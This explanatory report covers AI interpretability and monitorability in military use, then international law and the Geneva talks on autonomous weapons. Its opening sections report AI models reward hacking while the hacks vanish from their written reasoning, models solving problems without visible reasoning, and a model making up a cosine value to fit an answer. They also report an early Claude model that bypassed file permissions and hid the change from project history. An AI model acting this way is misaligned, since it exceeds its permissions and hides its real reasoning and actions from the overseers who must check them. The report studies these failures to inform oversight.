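Written reasoning can also become less honest through training. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts here are "reward hacks", tricks that get a good score without doing the task properly, such as making software pass its tests without fixing the fault. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

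| | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose to 126, in line with the signs, the unmentioned ones would have increased from about 11 to 46. The openly mentioned ones would have fallen only slightly, from 89 to 80, although the telltale words became much rarer. A supervisor who searched the reasoning for those words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved, even though hacks were becoming more common.

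In a comparable Google run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and hack-related mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it compares only two runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

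A military customer could easily ask for the same thing without realising it. An army that wanted rationales to follow its doctrine might have its supplier mark down any that cited improper considerations. The rationales would look better, but the army would need a separate test to find out whether the recommendations had also changed.

### Forty minutes of work with nothing on the page

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

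One test has models solve mathematics problems without writing any working, and rates the difficulty of the problems by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate study, used a wider set of tasks and put Astra's time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. This is how long people need for problems that Astra gets right half the time without writing out its reasoning. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The researchers had earlier forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

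These figures measure what Astra can do when it has no room to write out its reasoning, and it may still do so in ordinary use. But Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, a change OpenAI calls unintentional. The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they still have trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words. It gave no figures for how often models do this without instruction.

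This weakens the defence based on difficult hints. If a model needs to write out its working only for problems that would take a gifted student more than 40 minutes, it could make many of the judgments in a staff plan without doing so. Planning a river crossing differs from solving a maths problem, so the comparison is loose, but the general conclusion is clear enough.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI looked for the source of the trend. They found that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Much of a model's general ability also comes from pretraining, so an army probably can't order a model that has the latest abilities but lacks this one.

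### Taking a model's internal values apart

If the written reasons may be incomplete, the alternative is to look at the computation. Single units are of little use, since many respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the list of values *x* from one layer of the language model, turns it into a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

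```
f  = ReLU(E × x + e)
x̂  = D × f + d
loss = |x − x̂|²  +  λ × (sum of the entries of f)
```

Training determines the parameters E, D, e and d. The first term of the loss penalises a poor copy. The second penalises using many entries, or large ones, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The toy network that stored five features as a pentagon in two numbers shows why the penalty helps. When only the second feature is present, the two numbers are 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder that has learned the five directions can rebuild the two numbers exactly, either with the second feature at 1 or with the first and third features at 1.62 each. The entries add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the first reading, which is the correct one.

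Researchers then look at the passages of text that activate each entry most strongly and give it a name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with up to 34 million entries. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. Typically fewer than 300 entries were active at once, few enough for a person to read through. These accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's values, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

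### How Claude added 36 and 59

A list of active features is still not an explanation of how the model got from the question to the answer. Attribution graphs are an attempt to supply one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works on one prompt at a time:

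1. Researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate a large part of the model's computation, so that named features stand in for its mixed units.
2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. Wherever the imitation differs from the real model, they add a correction marked "error".
3. They hold fixed the model's choices about which earlier words to draw on. The effect of one feature on another then becomes a simple product, the first feature's activity times a weight.
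4. They draw these effects as arrows from the words of the prompt to the output, remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the result at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the result must end in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

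When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph contained no such procedure. The model had learned to describe addition from text by people who use the school method, but it had learned to add in a different way.

The unfaithful account still has some value, because anyone can follow the school method and confirm that the answer is 95. A reason can justify an answer without having caused it, and for a single sum the justification is enough. The cause matters when predicting the next answer. Someone who believed the model used the school method would expect it to be as reliable on twenty-digit numbers as on two-digit ones, but a mixture of estimates and memorised endings may not be.

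Another example in the companion paper is closer to headquarters work. The researchers asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute internally, and mentioned that they had got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the 4 to find a cosine that would fit. The written steps follow logically from one another, but the model made up the cosine value they start from.

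### A quarter of the prompts

The researchers got a satisfying insight from about one in four of the prompts they tried. Even for short prompts, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph. The error corrections can hide important steps, and the method doesn't explain why the model drew on particular words, because it holds those choices fixed. The researchers acknowledge that the published examples are successes, so these examples are poor evidence of what a graph of a long operational plan would look like.

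The same month, a Google DeepMind team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) raised a more practical objection to sparse autoencoders. The team tested whether they helped detect harmful requests, including requests unlike those in the training data, and compared them with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw internal values fitted to answer a single yes-or-no question. The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests, where detectors that used the autoencoder's features did clearly worse. The team moved its effort to other methods, though it still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring data when nobody knows what to look for.

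Here the probe gives more reliable warnings than the readable method, but it gives no reasons for them.

Two results from 2026 are more encouraging. In its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described an early version of the model that bypassed its file permissions and then kept the change out of the project's history. Features associated with concealment were active while it did so, which gave the investigators information that the actions alone did not. Anthropic researchers also introduced natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a model turns a set of internal values into a paragraph of English and another copy rebuilds the values from the paragraph. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt values are close to the originals. The paragraphs are far easier to read than a graph, but they can contain false details, because a paragraph can be partly wrong and still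 carry enough information to rebuild the values.

Both serve investigators who have the model's weights and time to follow up a lead. AISI summarises its December findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and judges that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### What a staff officer can check

None of this research reaches a headquarters, because the companies behind Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude do not release their models' weights, and a planner with a deadline would have no use for a graph that takes hours to read. The planner gets a written rationale, often with links to sources and sometimes with a statement of confidence. Several of the leading models show only a summary of their chain of thought, so even the visible reasoning may be a summary of the model's own account of how it reached its answer.

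| On the screen | Can be checked in minutes | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | Single facts and sums | Whether they produced the recommendation |
| Linked source | Whether it exists, supports the sentence and is recent | Whether a more important source is missing |
| "90% confident" | Nothing, from one answer | Whether such answers are right 90% of the time |

The links are the most useful of the three. Suppose the model recommends the northern crossing because the bridge there will carry 70 tonnes, and links to an engineer's report. An officer can open the report in a minute and may find that it gives the limit as 40 tonnes, or that it dates from 2016. The date of the source would have been the useful thing to know about the school in Minab. The officer doesn't need a theory of how the model works to check this, and if the bridge can't carry the tanks, the plan is wrong whether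 or not the report influenced the recommendation.

Checking every link will not reveal considerations that the rationale omits. For example, a model might have favoured the northern crossing because the question described it first. The officer can use the researchers' approach and ask again in a new conversation, with the order of the crossings reversed or the commander's preference removed. If the recommendation changes, something besides the bridge influenced it.

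An officer can also test a stated reason by changing a fact. If the officer tells the model that the bridge carries only 40 tonnes and it still recommends the northern crossing, but for new reasons, then the bridge limit was not decisive. Because the model's word selection is partly random, one repeat proves little, and four or five are better. An unchanged answer doesn't always mean the rationale was bad, since several good reasons may each be enough to support the recommendation. These tests can expose a bad rationale in ten minutes, but passing them doesn't prove that a rationale is good.

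A confidence statement is the hardest to use. It is more text from the model and, like a recogniser's score, it means little until somebody has checked it against many past answers. A short log of answers marked "90%" can mislead, because a model that is right only 70% of the time will still get at least nine right in about one in seven sets of ten. A hundred answers would usually expose the difference, but planning staffs rarely have a hundred comparable cases with known outcomes, because they can't observe what would have happened under an option they didn't choose, such as the southern crossing.

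## Rules that ask for understandable weapons

Several sets of rules require some kind of understanding before military AI can be used. Most require that people can foresee what a weapon will do and that somebody can check how its makers built and tested it. Few require anyone to know how a network gets from an image to a label.

### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law limits how states and armed groups may fight. Its fullest rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, and bans weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. The principle of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated.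 Under the rules on precautions, those who plan or approve an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

Long before any attack, Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers base this review partly on test results, and they normally consider only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon.

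The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol. The US military nevertheless has its own versions of the rules on attacks in its Law of War Manual and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

These provisions concern what people expect, verify and decide. None mentions explanations, so lawyers can disagree about whether they require any understanding of a network's inner steps. The texts that armed forces have written specifically for AI are more explicit about understanding, but not much more precise.

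### "Appropriate" understanding

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It is best known for requiring that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing and training to ensure that weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and designers must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

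That last phrase comes closer than most rules to requiring an explanation of the mechanism. But the directive doesn't identify the relevant personnel or set a standard for the explanation. A developer could argue that one engineer who can explain the design is enough, even if nobody on the ship can.

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI apply to all its AI, not just weapons. One principle is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". Under this principle, methods, data sources and documentation should also be auditable.

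Both texts predate the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. The directive still seems to be in force, since Oliverio described it as a requirement in September. It is less clear whether the 2020 principles still apply. The strategy's passage on "responsible AI" is about ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on lawful use, not traceability. However, the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles, so they apply at least there while the directive is in force.

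NATO adopted a principle of "explainability and traceability" in 2021. Its central demand, quoted by West Point law professor Scott Sullivan in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), is that AI be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Sullivan complains that NATO's later revision of its strategy reaffirmed the principle without setting any goals for it. He makes a similar complaint about the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States and other countries adopted in 2023. The declaration calls for "transparent and auditable" methods, data and documentation, which Sullivan thinks covers what goes into a model but not the model itself. His criticism is fair, though the declaration also calls for training users well enough to understand a system's capabilities and limitations.

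Britain's rule is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive that puts a set of 2022 principles into practice. Those principles require relevant individuals to "appropriately" understand AI systems and their outputs. The 2022 policy accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. It requires instead that people can audit "either the systems or their outputs" well enough to satisfy whoever is accountable, so a network that nobody can interpret could comply if people can check its results.

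"Appropriate" is a sensible word in a rule that has to cover both a payroll program and a missile, but the people who want to use a system also tend to decide how much understanding is appropriate. These texts also don't expressly require an explanation to be faithful. An inspector who checked only whether trained operators could understand the interface would have passed the navy display with the false message "flagged for high speed".

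### Effects, not mechanisms

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC was concerned that a weapon with unpredictable effects is likely to be indiscriminate.

A weapon with a simple mechanism can have less predictable effects than one whose mechanism nobody understands, as two invented cases show. In the first, a ship's defensive gun uses a neural network that nobody can interpret. If the crew switch it on for thirty seconds over empty sea, and it can fire only at objects approaching faster than any aircraft nearby, they can predict fairly well what it might hit. In the second, a mine explodes under any passing vehicle. Its mechanism is easy to understand, but nobody can predict who will drive over it next month.

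Diplomats have tried to write such a requirement into an international text. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

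The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft as of that December, would prohibit using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". It would require states to make sure, through realistic tests and training, that people understand the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. States would also have to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings without human intervention, including through learning during use.

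The December draft did not mention explainability. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in a January consultation noticed that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked in *Box IV* (2026) for that language to be restored, with explainability included.

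By July a new draft had restored the language. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The ICRC read this paragraph together with the ban on effects that people cannot anticipate, and saw both as ways to carry out the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. On that reading, the purpose of explainability is to help people foresee effects.

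The experts were still disputing the wording when they met for the last time. On 2 September, in the session transcribed as the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico welcomed the references to predictability, explainability and traceability. Delegations disagreed over whether to qualify these terms with "adequately" or "sufficiently".

The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a revision the next day. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the paragraph's terms as agreed in humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning, and he had added clarification in response. He had also changed other wording to require that a matter "can be understood", because understanding is "difficult to ensure".

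The delegations had a point about shared meaning, since researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting ways. But in den Bosch's change of verb matters, because a requirement that officers understand a weapon's effects is about particular people, while a requirement that the effects can be understood is about the weapon and its documentation. A clear 400-page test report might satisfy the second requirement even if nobody on the ship has read it.

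The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it the following week to the committee preparing the November conference (transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He said the measures for reducing risk over a weapon's life rest on a requirement that its use and anticipated effects "can be understood". Austria complained that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch wrote that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

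These texts differ in who has to understand and what they have to understand. The Geneva entry uses the December 2025 draft.

| Text | Who must understand | What | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Trained operators | Interface | "Readily" |
| | "Relevant personnel" | Technologies and data sources | Not specified |
| Pentagon principle, 2020 | "Relevant personnel" | Technology, development, operating methods | "Appropriate" |
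| NATO principle, 2021 | Not specified | AI applications | "Appropriately" |
| British policy | "Relevant individuals" | Systems and their outputs | "Appropriately" |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Users and those who approve use | Capabilities and limitations | "Sufficiently" |
| ICRC position, 2021 | Not specified | Effects | "Sufficiently" |
| Geneva draft | Operators and chain of command | Capabilities, limitations, effects | "Adequately" anticipated |

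Only the two US texts expressly mention the technology, and even for those, a general grasp of how the system works might be enough. The second column does not mention investigators. Several texts provide for audits, and the Geneva draft required states to have effective procedures for investigating possible violations. But the draft did not require a weapon to keep a record of what it received, recommended or did, which an investigator would need first.

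### Which systems the Geneva text covers

The adopted text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that recommends a target for an officer to approve therefore seems to fall outside this description. That would exclude Maven as officers normally use it, along with the language models in headquarters.

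Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the boundary is less clear. The definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", and depends on what the combination can do. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, a program that advises an officer in the morning might feed an autonomous weapon in the afternoon. Sari points out that such components might then need an Article 36 review even though they are not weapons, and that it isn't clear whether the drafters intended this.

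Turkey stated a narrower reading before the text was adopted. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, it understood the text as creating no new legal standards and no duty to share source code or training data. Under that reading, states can still audit their own systems, but an outside body investigating a strike could not use the text to demand the model.

The ICRC wanted two additions that would have reduced how much users need to understand. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for all others to be limited to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is always a military object, but a bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, so attacking buses requires recent information about how people are using them. Earlier drafts had included the limit, but the July draft did not.

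### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

In November 2026, the members of the CCW met to decide what to do with the experts' work. Most of those who spoke wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. The campaign Stop Killer Robots published its tally in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one.

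The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. It had made the same argument to the preparatory committee in September, adding that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the last two days. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

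The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. States will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That decision also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

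Little has changed for commanders. The September text may influence national rules, but it is not binding, and a clause on explainability could disappear from the next draft as it did from the December draft. Any legal duty to understand an AI system must still come from national rules or from the older law on attacks.

### Does opacity make an attack unlawful?

Some lawyers think that the older law already rules out much use of opaque systems. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

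1. The law requires the person who approves an attack to judge whether the target is military, whether the civilian harm would be excessive, and whether further checks are feasible.
2. That judgment must rest on information the person can assess.
3. An opaque system gives a result without showing what information it used or how it weighed it.
4. The person therefore cannot assess the result.
5. So nobody can lawfully approve an attack in reliance on it.

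Sullivan supports most of these steps but states the last one less firmly. He argues that people cannot judge an opaque system's outputs by the standards of humanitarian law. For the first two steps, he cites a US naval handbook that requires an "honest determination" based on all the relevant facts available, and Canada's standard of an "honest and reasonable expectation".

His best example concerns civilians who take a direct part in the fighting and so lose their protection while they do. States have not agreed on what counts as taking a direct part, and it depends on context. If software uses thousands of phone records to flag a man as a fighter, an officer who doesn't know which records mattered has little basis for an honest determination.

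Proportionality also gives the argument some force. Sullivan quotes Germany's view that "no abstract calculations" are possible when assessing military advantage. If a program combined expected deaths and military value into a single score, an officer who accepted it would not know how the program had weighed one against the other, and would hardly have done the weighing the law requires. A designer can avoid this problem by having the program estimate only the deaths and leaving the officer to weigh them against the military value.

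The third step is the weakest because it treats the information a system uses and the way its network weighs that information as one thing. An officer can often see a system's sources and their dates without knowing how the network combined them. An operator who sees a tank in the video can verify the target directly. In the case of the school in Minab, the information that officials say was missing was about the building, not about any network. Many recommendations are hard to check in this way, but that is as much because other evidence is lacking as because the network is hard to understand.

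In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, considers another reply, that good test results might be enough to satisfy the law. People already trust many things they can't explain because those things have worked before. But Boothby warns that a system may reach right answers in tests for wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning may later produce disastrous answers. The radar networks that scored 99% partly by recognising the grass are a documented example of right answers reached for wrong reasons.

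Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds that depend on what a system does and how bad a mistake would be. He does not conclude that the law forbids every unexplained system. A decision to use nuclear weapons might require a trustworthiness score of ten out of ten, and other uses of force a high or very high score. Tests would have to use the same kinds of data and tasks as real operations, and a new use of the system would need new legal advice.

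One of his conditions is that testers have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly, including bias, deception by the AI and enemy hacking, and test for all of them. This is probably impossible, because the most troublesome shortcuts in a trained network are the ones nobody has thought of, so nobody can be sure the list is complete. A state that took the condition literally could field very few systems, but one that relaxed it would have to say how much risk it accepted that the tests had missed a shortcut.

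Boothby also argues that commanders may assume the systems their state issues are lawful, within the limits set by the weapon review. This is reasonable because reviewers can work with the developers and examine a network's failures, and a captain has no way to repeat months of testing. But the assumption doesn't extend to each target, so a commander still has to decide what to attack, as a soldier with a lawful rifle does.

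A good test score doesn't settle that decision either. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time when it labels a building "military" (the figures here are invented). In 1,000 strikes on such buildings, about 20 would hit civilian ones. Humanitarian law sets no acceptable error rate, and the duty to verify applies to every attack. If two minutes with a public map would have exposed ten of the 20 mistakes, an officer who had two minutes could not use the 98% to justify skipping the check. The protocol also presumes that a school or a house is civilian in case of doubt, and an uncalibrated score is a poor measure of that doubt.

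Opacity alone probably doesn't make an attack unlawful, but it removes one way of meeting the duty to verify, and the officer needs another. That could be independent evidence about the target, or tests under conditions close to the actual ones combined with narrow limits on use. When an officer has neither and approves a name from an unexplained list in less than a minute, Sullivan's argument is hard to answer. Boothby himself doubts that legal objections would stop a state fighting for survival from using a system that gave it a large advantage.

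### Reconstructing a recommendation

Investigators may also need to establish, after an attack, how a system reached its decisions. This problem came up on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions, as well as how autonomous it is. Chapa explained that a small change in the input to a statistical system can change its output substantially, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a more complex system reached a particular recommendation.

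Part of this difficulty comes from poor records. An investigator who has the original image and the exact version of a recogniser can run it again and will almost always get the same label. With a language model, the investigator also needs the original output, because a second run may produce different words. If the system drew on a database, the investigator needs a copy of the relevant entries from that day, because someone may have corrected them since. Armed forces that retrain a model every few weeks, or use one that a company runs and later retires, will be unable to replay a decision unless they arrange in advance to keep access to the version that made it.

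Replaying a recommendation shows what the system did but not why. The investigator can then change one item at a time, as researchers did with the radar images. If removing a single database entry makes a site disappear from the target list, the recommendation depended on that entry. This method won't reveal the network's inner steps, and it works less well when many small items contributed together. Boothby raises another problem with linked AI systems, where each works on the output of another. Investigators would need records from every system to find where an error entered.

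Other witnesses doubted whether the people who approve strikes exercise judgment. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A person may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation and still be formally responsible for it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised meaningful judgment before a strike.

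On this point, an ordinary log may be more useful than an explanation of the model. It can record what was on the officer's screen, which sources the officer opened, and how many seconds passed between the recommendation and the approval. If the officer approved a recommendation in four seconds without opening any sources, that would be strong evidence that nobody checked it. A ten-minute delay would be weaker evidence that someone did, since the officer may have been looking at something else.

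## Proposals for using systems that nobody can explain

A commander faced with an opaque system could assign it a handler, as with a working dog, replace it with a model people can understand, or rely on tests and tight limits on its use. Each proposal has serious defenders, and all three can be tried on the same case.

Suppose a drone's radar picks up a vehicle. A network labels it "BMP-2, hostile, 0.93", and an officer has a minute to decide whether to attack. The BMP-2 is a Soviet-designed infantry fighting vehicle. *PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper written partly at the US Army Research Lab, describes this kind of use, in which the type of vehicle helps to show whether it is an ally or an enemy, and commanding officers make the final decision. The label "hostile" therefore rests partly on an assumption that any BMP-2 in the area belongs to the enemy. Studying the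 network cannot confirm that assumption, and in Ukraine both armies use BMP-2s.

### The handler

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or repair it after a mistake. Nobody is there to read a fully autonomous weapon's explanations during a mission, and reading them beforehand doesn't help because the angles, light and temperatures the weapon will meet are still unknown. If an officer supervises the system, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused a mistake, and a full one takes too long to read.

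Wood also worries that explanations may lead commanders to think that anyone who can read them can run the system. They might then move crews between similar systems after one general course, or treat explainability as a "check box" that permits use.

Wood's alternative is modelled on combat assault dogs. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with the dog knows when it will behave and when it may not. Wood's dog, Buddy, has six kinds of sniffing. One means that he has found food and needs to be leashed at once, since some human food can kill a dog. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know what Buddy's ordinary sniffing looks like. An animal psychologist may know far more about dogs in general and still predict Buddy's behaviour less well than Wood does.

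Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, sketches how handlers could work with military AI. They would join while developers are still training the system, so that they see the data and the early mistakes, and would try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would judge whether conditions suit the system, be able to halt a strike, and bear responsibility for the outcome. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults.

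A handler who had spent months trying to make the vehicle recogniser fail might have found that it labels tractors "BMP-2" when the radar points steeply down. If the drone was almost overhead, the handler could then reject the label without knowing why the network makes this mistake. The arrangement also identifies the "relevant personnel", a term the Pentagon's rules leave vague.

Wood argues for this approach but offers no experiments. The StarCraft players in DARPA's programme who learned the conditions in which their AI failed used it more selectively, which supports him. The people who predicted 14 decisions of the tank game's AI got no better at predicting them, but they had only two hours. Wood's main historical case, the USS Vincennes, is ambiguous. He cites an account that blames the crew's overconfidence in the ship's combat system, while Kahn and colleagues cite the same event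 as an example of a crew that rejected a correct identification. In both accounts the problem was how people worked with the system, which is Wood's point, but the accounts imply opposite lessons for training.

### Updates and unfamiliar senses

Unlike a dog, a network can change overnight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a handler knows how the recogniser labels each of 1,000 test images. An update then corrects 30 of its mistakes and introduces 30 new ones. Its accuracy is the same, but the handler is now wrong about how it labels 60 of the images and doesn't know which.

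Wood's closest reply is that handlers should take part in repairs and have a say in any retraining. That helps if they also get time to learn the new version. An armed force could freeze the software throughout a deployment, or run every new version on the handler's collection of known cases and list the labels that changed. Producing the list would take hours instead of months, but it would miss changes in situations outside the collection.

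Another difference is that people understand much of why a dog behaves as it does. A dog's nose is far better than ours, but hunger, fear and tiredness are familiar, and they show in its posture. A recogniser may depend on the texture of grass, which a person would never notice, and the screen can show the same box and score whether the label is right or wrong. Wood points out that pilots and tank commanders also develop a feel for their machines, which have no senses like ours. But a failing engine often vibrates before it stops, and a network may give no such warning. People also need feedback to develop a feel for a system. A dog's handler usually finds out whether there was a bomb under the road, but an officer who relies on a recogniser may never learn whose vehicle was destroyed.

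Wood himself lists several ways the comparison fails. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Poisoned training data and electronic warfare can cause errors that have no equivalent in a dog. Handlers may also grow too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing handlers with the program rather than the vehicle that carries it, so that losing a drone does not mean losing the partner.

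Enemy deception is a bigger problem for the handler than attachment. In months of joint training, a handler learns how the recogniser behaves, but only in situations that their own side thought of. An enemy who captures a drone can run the same network thousands of times in private, looking for a paint scheme or netting pattern that changes the label the network gives. The handler will first see the result in battle.

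### Replacing the network

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions from the start, rather than give the officer an opaque one. A separate explanation can never match an opaque model completely, because if it did, nobody would need the opaque model. Even an explanation that reproduces nearly all of the model's outputs may still rely on different inputs. Rudin also shows two heat maps of one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, although one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other is for "transverse flute".

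The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. DARPA illustrated this trade-off with a graph in the announcement of its Explainable AI programme, and Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, a brief on military uses, calls it a "cardinal problem". Rudin points out that DARPA's graph was not based on any data, and offers three pieces of evidence against the trade-off:

- COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors. On records from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about equally accurate.
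- On a fixed set of data about New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the models let the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.
- A 2018 credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well.

Rudin argues that when many models fit the same data about equally well, as the speed and altitude rules did with the missile tracks, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read.

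One readable form is a scoring sheet, which a clerk can check by hand. An algorithm picks a few factors and gives each a whole number of points. Rudin gives an example for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. A 22-year-old with three previous arrests, one of them for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point each for the number of arrests, the ordinance arrest and being under 25. The sheet converts three points into a risk of 88.1%.

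All of this evidence comes from tables in which every column already has a meaning. A 128-by-128-pixel radar image has 16,384 brightness values, and a rule based on the brightness of one particular pixel would make no sense. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them.

A scoring sheet could still help after the network has labelled the vehicle, by combining that label with facts such as the direction the vehicle came from and whether it answered a friendly radio signal. One line of the sheet might read "BMP-2: 3 points towards hostile". An officer whose allies also drive BMP-2s would see at once that this line was wrong for the area.

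### Comparing parts of a picture

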